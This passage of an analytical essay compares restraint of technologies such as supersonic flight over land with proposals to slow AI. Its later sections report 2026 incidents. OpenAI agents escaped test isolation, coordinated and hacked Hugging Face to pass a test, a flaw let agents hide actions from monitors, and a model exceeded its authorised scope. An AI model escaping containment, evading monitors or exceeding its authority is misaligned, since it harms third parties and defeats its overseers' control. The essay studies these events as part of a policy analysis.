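Congress acted before the FAA did. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against spending more on the American supersonic airliner, a few days after a similar vote in the House of Representatives. President Nixon wanted the aircraft, and airlines had reserved 122 of them. Opponents objected to the boom, to noise around airports and to spending public money on an aircraft that mostly rich people would fly in. Some also feared that its exhaust would thin the ozone layer. Boeing, which was to build it, did not continue the project with private money.

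The senators refused to subsidize the aircraft but did not ban it. Private investors could have stepped in, and none did, so the incentive depended heavily on the government. But the senators turned down something that the president, the airlines and the manufacturer all wanted, partly because of the harm.

The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. Researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, and the FAA thought it had no good way to monitor or control booms, so it limited speed instead. No civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over the United States without a special authorisation. The FAA said it wanted to protect people from booms and did not object to speed itself. It added that aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, and it created the authorisations partly so that someone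 could demonstrate this.

In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to aircraft over the sea whose booms reached the American coast. West Germany, Switzerland and several other countries also barred civil supersonic flight over their land.

### Did the ban ruin Concorde?

British and French manufacturers built 20 Concordes, of which 14 carried paying passengers, seven for each country's national airline. Service ran from 1976 to 2003. The British and French governments never recovered the more than £1 billion they had spent on development.

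The American ban closed the routes between the east and west coasts to Concorde, but it does not fully explain why Concorde had few passengers. It had few even on its best routes, from London and Paris to New York, which ran almost entirely over the sea, where it could fly at Mach 2. In 1997 a return ticket between London and New York cost just under $8,000, more than 30 times the cheapest fare.

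Concorde burned about as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with four times as many seats. Each used roughly 80 tonnes per crossing, or about 260 US gallons per seat on the 100-seat Concorde and 65 on the 747. American airlines paid about 13 cents a gallon in 1973, so the extra fuel would have cost about $25 per seat. By 1981 they paid about a dollar a gallon, which raised the extra cost to almost $200.

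Pan Am and TWA, Concorde's most important customers, gave up their options to buy it at the end of January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted the final ban and nine months before oil prices jumped, so neither event drove them away. The proposed ban may have influenced them, since they had known about it for almost three years. But Pan Am complained about the aircraft's range, its small number of seats and the high fares it would need. Concorde also cost at least twice as much to buy as a 747.

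The Soviet Union offers a rough test of how supersonic travel would have done without a ban on flying over land. Its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, now Almaty in Kazakhstan. The service did not have to pay shareholders, and voters could not stop it. It began in November 1977 and ended after seven months and 55 passenger flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable and had a very noisy cabin, and a test aircraft crashed shortly before the service ended, so it is a poor guide to how a better aircraft would have done. But if permission to fly over land had been the main thing supersonic travel needed, the Soviet service should have lasted longer.

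The strongest argument for blaming the bans is that they limited sales. Spreading £1 billion of development over 14 aircraft adds more than £70 million to the cost of each, while spreading it over 140 adds about £7 million. Without bans over land, airlines might have bought enough Concordes to pay for a better successor. As with American reactors, the effects of regulation and cost are hard to separate completely. But Concorde would have burned as much fuel per seat over Kansas as over the Atlantic, so it would probably have failed even without the ban. The ban probably did more to discourage companies that might have built later supersonic airliners than to cause Concorde's failure.

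### The proposed replacement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14304 on 6 June 2025, directing the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard in its place. The deadline for repeal was 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review (2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026.

Under the proposal, a civil aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if its boom's overpressure at the ground never exceeded 0.11 psf. This is about a tenth of the weakest booms planned for Oklahoma City and an eighteenth of Concorde's. Once an operator had shown the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that it could stay under the limit, it would not need permission for individual flights.

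The FAA still has no agreed figure for how much boom people will tolerate. It instead chose 0.11 psf, the pressure at which the boom effectively disappears. The figure comes from a NASA flight experiment and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms in New England. At or below that pressure, the researchers found only a low rumble and booms too faint to hear.

The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and the air near the ground is usually much warmer than the air at cruising altitude. As a shock wave descends, its lower part enters warmer air and moves ahead of its upper part, which bends the wave's path upward. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground, and people below hear only a rumble.

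In calm air, the wave therefore turns back if the aircraft is flying more slowly than sound travels at ground level. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 1,225 kilometres per hour at the ground and 1,062 at cruising altitude, so the highest boomless speed is 1,225 ÷ 1,062, or about Mach 1.15. When there is wind at cruising altitude, the limit applies to the aircraft's speed over the ground, so a pilot has to fly slower relative to the air with a tailwind and can fly faster with a headwind.

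For the 3,980 kilometres between New York and Los Angeles, leaving out climb and descent, the flight times would be:

| Wind at cruising altitude | Highest boomless speed | Boomless flight | Ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mach 1.15 | 3 h 15 min | 4 h 24 min | 1 h 9 min |
| Tailwind of 100 km/h | Mach 1.06 | 3 h 15 min | 3 h 58 min | 43 min |
| Headwind of 100 km/h | Mach 1.25 | 3 h 15 min | 4 h 57 min | 1 h 42 min |

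An aircraft flying at Mach 1.7, the speed the American company Boom Supersonic plans for its Overture airliner over the sea, would save about 2 hours 12 minutes in calm air. Passengers on boomless flights would therefore get about half the benefit of supersonic speed. Air resistance is also especially high just above Mach 1. On a cold day, or over high ground, the boomless speed limit is lower still. An airline would need good weather data along the whole route, and the FAA says it can't estimate what all this would cost.

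NASA has already shown that the technique works, and Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in early 2025 with a small test aircraft called the XB-1. NASA's X-59 takes a different approach. Its long, thin shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a quiet thump. By 4 June 2026 it had made 15 test flights, none faster than Mach 0.95, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The proposal would not yet permit airliners of this kind if their thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, even if nobody minded it. Aerospace America points out that the limit is based on pressure, not on loudness or annoyance.

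Airlines will need more than this one rule. *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA plans a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, later in 2026 and wants to finish both by mid-2027. The agency doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an aircraft before then. Congress may also speed up the process. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version on 22 July. The House bill would give the FAA a year to remove the ban and until 1 April 2027 to set a noise standard for supersonic aircraft, according to the National Law Review. The 1973 ban stays in force until the FAA or Congress finishes.

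### Delay or steering?

The reasons for lifting the ban fit the view that bans only postpone a technology. The White House's executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, says the rules had held back American ingenuity and handed leadership to "foreign adversaries". The FAA called the ban "outdated" after the president ordered its repeal. Dafoe would see competitive pressure here, although no foreign airline flies a supersonic aircraft. The FAA says the worries about booms "remain true today", so Americans have not changed their minds about the noise.

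On the other hand, the FAA's proposal would still bar Concorde from flying at supersonic speed over land. It would allow only a slower and far quieter kind of supersonic flight, which officials said in 1973 might one day be possible. This looks much more like steering the technology than postponing it.

The ban itself, however, did little to steer designers toward quieter aircraft. It limited speed regardless of noise, so a company that designed a quiet supersonic aircraft could not sell it for supersonic flight over land. The FAA issued its first special authorisation in 2003, 30 years after the ban began, and has issued only four in all. NASA did much of the research on quieter booms with public money. The FAA might have attracted private designers sooner by setting a noise limit decades ago, when it became possible to measure and predict booms reliably.

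To decide whether a lifted ban was control or only delay, it helps to ask whether the harm comes back with the technology. If airlines resume making the same booms, the ban only put them off. If they fly without the booms, the public has got what it wanted. On the present proposal the answer is control, but several details could change that:

- The limit is interim. The executive order requires a permanent standard, and the FAA must weigh whether it is economically reasonable as well as whether communities accept it.
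- The FAA doesn't propose to regulate focus booms, the louder booms that an aircraft makes as it accelerates past Mach 1 or turns sharply, because they are brief and affect small areas.
- Operators would prove in advance that they can stay under the limit, and the FAA is asking whether it should check only their method of proving it. The FAA would then know less about what people hear during ordinary flights.

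Noise campaigners and environmental groups are preparing to oppose the rule, and a court challenge is likely if it becomes final, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). If the FAA later raises the limit to suit manufacturers, the view that the ban only delayed supersonic flight over land will look much stronger. Even then, the ban would have spared people under the main routes the noise for half a century, which is a benefit whether or not it lasts.

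### Applying the five tests

There was some incentive to fly supersonic over land, but it was modest. Airlines reserved the Boeing aircraft, and United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15 Overtures if they met its requirements. But Concorde and the Tu-144 lost money, and Aerion, an American company that planned a supersonic business jet with a boomless cruise, ran out of money in 2021 despite announcing billions of dollars in orders. The only gain the FAA can quantify is $2.4 million saved on paperwork over five years.

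The ban was about as deliberate as any decision in the four cases. The FAA identified a harm, asked the people affected about it, and wrote a rule to prevent it.

The rule restricted only one use of the technology. Concorde flew over the oceans for 27 years, and air forces have never stopped flying supersonic jets. A sonic boom is heard only near the flight path, so each country could protect its own people without a treaty. Kelly expected a technology banned in one place to thrive in another. That did not happen here, though the Soviet record suggests the reason was cost more than restraint.

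The US ban has lasted 53 years, nearly twice as long as Concorde was in service. Repealing it would not allow supersonic flight over other countries, and the UN's aviation body doesn't expect to finish an international standard for sonic booms until 2031.

Passengers kept flying on slower jets, which became much cheaper and used less fuel. The replacement rule may have a worse side effect, because it limits boom pressure but not fuel use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones. The FAA expects its proposal to have no environmental impact and has not planned a full environmental assessment.

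## How far the four cases resemble AI

The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, and the government enforced it with little more than a speed limit. People who want to slow AI often cite histories like this one. To get from them to a conclusion about AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. Societies have deliberately held back technologies that some people wanted, and kept it up for decades.
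2. They did so through ordinary laws and institutions.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made restraint possible.
4. Restraint that is no stricter than in the past would be enough for AI.

The first two premises hold up fairly well. Austria, Italy and Germany gave up reactors, most of Europe kept GM crops off its fields, and governments ended nearly all production of CFCs, all without a secret police. The halt in American reactor building is weaker evidence, because cost may explain much of it. The third and fourth premises are much harder to defend.

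### Heninger's case that history carries over

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that Americans would build no new nuclear plant until 2023. The listener would probably assume the reason was a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. On Heninger's account, regulators made plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. He admits that the dates are slightly unfair, since a reactor begun in 1973 was finished in 2016. He thinks regulation could hold back AI in the same way while the rest of the economy grows. He is responding to people such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who gives AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world but thinks that without it, we will more likely than not be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

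Heninger points to two features that would make AI easier to regulate than most technologies. First, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Second, the leading AI models need a great deal of computing, which is expensive and easy to track. AI's dependence on a few companies resembles the case of CFCs, which a small number of chemical companies made.

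Heninger answers the objection that research would simply move abroad by arguing that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation typically doesn't re-form in another country. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat and follows an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. He concludes that it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it.

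These examples are weaker than he suggests. Reactor designs may have changed little because the old ones work. The best Western vaccines used a new method that Russian and Chinese companies had not mastered, so the difference is weak evidence about the effects of regulation. AI research also has two large centres, the United States and China, and rules that crushed it in one would not stop it in the other. At least one entry on his longer list of undeveloped technologies is wrong. He includes atomic gardening, in which breeders irradiate plants to produce useful mutations, but a reader pointed out that most Texan grapefruit and Californian rice come from varieties bred this way.

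### Would a long pause need a police state?

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, two critics of proposals to pause AI, think restraint would do far more harm than Heninger allows. Barnett argues that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state to last. Belrose fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely. Heninger summarises their worry as follows: research would move to places with fewer rules, and better algorithms would eventually let someone build a dangerous system on a personal computer, so the authorities would have to watch everyone.

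Two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, supply figures for this worry. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, and take the slower of the two estimates for algorithms. The cost of matching that run during a pause would then be:

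| Progress during the pause | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and hardware improve as before | $345,000 | $2 | Under a cent |
| Algorithms stop improving, hardware continues | $63 million | $1 million | $950 |
| Both improve at a tenth of the old speed | $450 million | $136 million | $19 million |

Such trends can't be trusted for 50 years, since chips will run into physical limits, but the table still shows where the disagreement lies. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically in a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. He is probably right, but that would only move us from the first row to the second. Chips also improve because people want faster phones and better games, which a pause in AI would not change. To reach the third row, governments would have to slow the chip industry itself or control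 who owns powerful chips. This would be more intrusive than anything in the four cases, though still far short of a police state.

The halt in American reactor building partly sustained itself. Korzekwa notes in AI Impacts that when regulators and protesters reduced the number of plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Reactors therefore stayed expensive, and the authorities had fewer and fewer projects to block. A pause in AI would probably work the other way, because the AI it prohibited would get cheaper to build each year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain needs very little energy and data to perform as it does. They see no reason why AI could not eventually match this, and they compare controlling such AI to tracking every human birth.

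Barnett and Heninger disagree less about a short pause than about a very long one. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause through a regulatory ratchet, in which rules keep tightening, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger grants that most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and he considers it useful for thinking about a century but much less so for a millennium. He also doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years. An institution survives, he says, only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and a police state will collapse once even its elite stops believing in it, as he thinks the Soviet Union did. That is a good argument against relying on a police state, but it is no reason to expect ordinary rules to last, since they also need each new generation's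 support and their opponents would be freer to campaign against them.

### Comparing the features

The outcomes of the earlier cases depended on where the harm fell, whether people had a substitute, whether rivals could gain an advantage, and whether outsiders could detect cheating.

| Technology | Where the harm falls | Substitute | Military advantage | How outsiders can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
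| Nuclear power | The country and its neighbours | Other power stations | Little from the power stations themselves | Reactors are large and take years to build |
| GM crops | Mostly near the field | Conventional seed | None | Laboratory tests, except for some edited plants |
| CFCs | The whole world | Other chemicals, within a few years | Hardly any | Air sampling, though cheats escaped notice for years |
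| Supersonic flight over land | Under the flight path | Slower jets | Large, but the ban exempted air forces | People hear the boom |
| AI | Anywhere from one user to the whole world | Narrower AI, for some purposes | Potentially large | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

AI has the least favourable entry in nearly every column. Its worst harms could be worldwide, as with CFCs, so one country's ban would not protect its people. Like a weapon, AI might also give an advantage to a country that refused to join a ban, and Dafoe's theory of competition predicts that restraint is weakest in that situation. None of the four cases combines worldwide harm with an advantage for countries that refuse to join.

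In Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies on their own. Some projects had a long and uncertain path to completion, with nothing to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the whole effort, or the public disliked the technology. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. The American supersonic airliner fits his list, since it had no ticket sales while the government was paying for it, and Congress could end it by refusing more money. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. It could do that because the programme was its own. Today AI companies sell each version of their models while they work on the next, and if one company stops, its customers can go to another.

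But the list fits CFCs poorly. Their makers had been selling a profitable product for decades, several large firms competed, and consumers valued their refrigerators. Governments ended production anyway, because companies could find substitutes. Maas was explaining why projects end when nobody forces them to, so AI's lack of the features he lists is weaker evidence that a treaty would fail. He adds, however, that AI also lacks many features that helped countries agree on bans.

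In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments put a hard limit on the computing used to train and run a neural network, and verify it through security measures in the chips. He argues that systems below the limit could substitute for more powerful ones, giving people nearly all the benefits they want. This is partly plausible, since a program that reads medical scans does not need to be better than people at everything. But companies also hope to sell systems that can do most kinds of work, and a narrow tool cannot replace those. Aguirre cites human cloning, changes to the human germ line and advanced biological weapons as technologies people have refused, but in most of these cases the temptation was weak or the refusal incomplete.

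His limit on computing would have the same weakness as the 1973 speed limit for aircraft. It would use computing as a stand-in for danger, as the 1973 rule used speed as a stand-in for noise. As algorithms improve, a training run below the limit would produce a more capable system, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same protection.

Public dislike is harder to judge. In 2022, Maas thought it was weaker for AI. In 2024, Aguirre cited polls in which a strong majority opposed building machines smarter than people. Europe's refusal of GM crops shows that dislike can matter, but Europeans could act on it by not buying the products. Someone whose employer or bank uses AI often has no such choice.

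### A much larger prize

Erdil and Besiroglu also reach a pessimistic conclusion about restraint, but for different reasons. They ask whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30 percent in a year. Output normally grows slowly, partly because the number of workers grows slowly. If software could do a person's work, companies could add workers by buying computers. Using one estimate of the brain's computing speed, they calculate that the computing needed to match a person would cost about $15,000, though some estimates of that speed are ten times higher. They think it is about as likely as not that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth.

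Regulation is one of nine counterarguments they examine. They accept that it could delay AI's effects, because large training runs leave a physical footprint that governments can find. But they judge it "unlikely" that regulation will prevent explosive growth. They say there is hardly any record of societies regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold, because few such technologies have existed. Their nearest example is the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, until the government gave up and repealed the laws.

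The English laws are poor evidence of whether a society can refuse a technology, because the English wanted the machines and were trying to keep them from others. As evidence about secrecy they are more useful, and they support Heninger's point that copying is much harder to stop than inventing. The closest thing to a refusal of the Industrial Revolution is nineteenth-century China's resistance to modern technology, which foreign power helped to break. A government that wanted to remove today's chatbots would have to stop copying, as the English customs officers tried to do, but one that wanted to prevent a kind of AI system that nobody has yet built might have better odds.

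The economic gains at stake in the four cases were small. Italy's refusal of nuclear power, for example, cost it roughly 0.15 percent of national output a year. A country that sat out one year of explosive growth while others enjoyed it would give up about 200 times as much, and the gap would widen every year. Nobody knows how a society would respond, because none has been offered a peaceful gain that large and been free to refuse it.

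Heninger replies that governments don't know that AI will be this valuable. They have only been told so, and advocates of other technologies have made similar claims. In the 1980s, promoters of Project Excalibur, an American plan for a space weapon, promised that it would destroy dozens of Soviet missiles at once, and the idea proved infeasible. Such doubt would weaken the temptation. But investors already believe to some extent that AI will be valuable. Korzekwa cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, and expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. His doubt about whether anyone was really tempted in the earlier cases hardly applies to AI.

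### When one system is enough

Korzekwa's most serious objection concerns the fourth premise. The risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. Restrictions that stopped most of the use therefore prevented most of the harm. The risks of AI may grow in the same way, but a single powerful system might also endanger the whole world. In that case, he says, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

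Suppose 20 organisations could build a dangerous system and each has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking a ban. If harm grows with quantity, the ban prevents 95 percent of it on average. But if one system is enough for disaster, the chance that at least one organisation builds it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. When some Chinese factories secretly went back to CFC-11, the breach was small and had little effect on the ozone layer. A similar breach of an AI ban could make the ban fail completely.

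This calculation assumes that the organisations decide independently, so it underestimates how well a well-run treaty could work, since the same inspectors would deter all of them. It also treats a late disaster as no better than an early one. If people used the extra years to learn how to make powerful systems safe, even a ban that was sometimes broken would be worth having, and Heninger's 50 years might be enough. The history of nuclear power or aviation can't show whether a single AI system could be enough to cause a disaster.

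Korzekwa thinks social norms are the part of the record that transfers best to AI. He says the world would be much safer if people thought building AI in defiance of regulations was as villainous as building an unlicensed reactor, but he is not confident that they will. The taboo on geoengineering worked because it kept a small scientific community away from a young subject, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Regulators also need to recognise a violation, and a data centre training a powerful model can look much like one updating a search engine. He sees the boards that approve medical experiments as a possible example for AI regulation, because a regulator with their incentives would be cautious, perhaps excessively so.

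### What the comparison with nuclear weapons adds

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI regulation will resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because states want AI for military as well as economic reasons. If they are right, the four civil cases are the wrong ones to compare with AI. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons, and the researchers she covers disagree about how much of that history applies to AI.

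Many researchers want governments to control chips as they control uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run it without having trained it, whereas nobody can copy a bomb this way. Other researchers point out that private companies lead in AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and that nothing has yet united opinion about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. However, one study in the review argues that inspectors could reduce the difficulty of checking an AI treaty to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons, if they concentrated on chips and prepared their methods in advance.

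Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even if the two technologies differ a lot. Researchers can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary of rivalry and deterrence and see what failed. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took the international control of atomic energy seriously. She adds that researchers learn something even when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

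She is right about the vocabulary and the boldness, but the lessons from failure need more similarity than she allows. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if a rival would see an AI treaty as an attempt to lock in American dominance, as the Soviet Union saw the plan. The two rivalries must therefore be similar, even if AI and uranium are not. Researchers who conclude that a nuclear policy would not suit AI have learned this mostly by studying AI.

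### Two senses of escape

People who say that AI could escape human control may mean that society cannot stop or steer the technology, as the autonomous technology thesis claims, or that a particular AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot reliably direct or stop it. A society could have either problem without the other. It might be unable to stop companies from racing to build AI, even though every system follows its owner's instructions. Or a government with the power to close every laboratory might leave one open, and a system there might escape its operators' control.

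OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills internally, with some safeguards reduced, when they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

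METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the attack with another research group, Redwood Research. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators cautioned that the records were vast and incomplete, and that they had used other AI agents to help read them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

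Nothing suggests that the agents were hostile. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the episode as a security problem, then came to see it as a result of models solving hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend. A system can therefore act without authorisation while trying to do the job it was given.

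Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for situations where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. But its staff could shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the episode a significant loss of control, while Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero. These views are compatible, because an incident that people contained in days is poor evidence about far more capable systems.

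The four cases cannot test this second kind of escape. Reactors have escaped their operators' control, as at Chernobyl, and GM pollen and CFCs spread far beyond where people release them. But a melting reactor core does not search for weaknesses in its containment, and engineers can calculate how thick a wall must be to hold it. Pollen comes closest, because it reproduces and is hard to recall, but it does not change its route to get around a fence. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in the barriers around them, so a barrier that had held against one set of agents might not hold against a more capable one. The record of refusing technologies contains nothing comparable, and even decades of successful bans would be no reason to be confident that an AI laboratory can contain what it builds.

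The second kind of escape also affects the first. A ban or a limit works only if the people who run the systems know what the systems are doing and tell the regulator. The Chinese foam makers who cheated knew they were using CFC-11, whereas OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had attacked another company, so an honest answer to an inspector that week would have been wrong. But accidents have often led governments to act when arguments had not. Merkel reversed her nuclear policy within days of Fukushima, and Korzekwa notes that opponents of a technology cite such events for decades. AI companies paused some of their own work after the 2026 incidents.

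## Attempts to slow or restrict AI up to 2026

When AI companies paused work in 2026, their executives made the decision without any law requiring it. The companies clearly had an incentive to continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). So if AI is a fifth case, it meets the test of incentive more easily than the other four. It is harder to establish whether anyone has deliberately held the technology back, how widely, and for how long.

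### The letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter that Bengio and Russell signed. The letter called for every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later.

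In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. The models of that year could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, he says, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is half of Collingridge's dilemma, that people can't foresee the need to control a technology while it is still easy to change. But governments could have used the extra time to train inspectors and write laws, as Amodei now urges them to do, and they would have faced fewer companies with less money at stake. Amodei also had an interest in the question, since Anthropic released its first Claude model in the same month as the open letter calling for a pause.

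More than 1,000 technology employees signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The letter asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports. Amodei took up the phrase in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage.

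Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI followed. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, both companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

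### OpenAI's pauses

The main company decisions since August are these:

| Decision | How long it lasted | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of models due for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI repaired its defences and resumed |
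| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About two months | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force in early December |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August it had said that it could not rule out "critical" ability, the top level in its safety rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, meaning the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It released Astra on 3 September,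 27 days after the first warning.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking features. Like the FAA's proposed noise limit, this restriction leaves the technology in use without the part that people feared, but OpenAI can lift its own restriction whenever it likes.

OpenAI's August pause was deliberate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models advanced faster than its safety work, and that it "will act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry had no shared standards. OpenAI reported that the pause brought significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the company's estimate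 that the new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing being monitored.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier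 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looked like the firmest decision of the three. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the successor keeps to its authorised scope, the decision counts as steering, because OpenAI held back a faulty product and replaced it with a better one. Otherwise it was only a delay.

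Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and thezvi's *AI #196* describes new models from OpenAI and Google in November, while Anthropic was delaying its own next one. These releases show that none of the companies thought it had to wait for another, but they don't show that anyone trained through a competitor's pause, because companies train models months before they sell them.

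A sceptic could also say that these pauses were ordinary prudence. A car maker stops the production line when the brakes fail, and nobody takes that as evidence that society controls cars. OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, so by carrying on OpenAI would have risked lawsuits and damage to its own network. AI Impacts doesn't count self-protection as resisting a temptation. Self-protection was surely part of OpenAI's motive, though not necessarily all of it.

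### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change clearly illustrates Dafoe's theory, since the company made its restraint depend on being ahead of its rivals.

In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, says Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because one rival would always refuse. Barrett's theory is more favorable to conditional promises, because a treaty is safe to sign if it takes effect only once a minimum number of members have joined. But Anthropic's offer required every rival to join, so the least cooperative company could block it.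 The offer also included no penalty for companies that stayed out.

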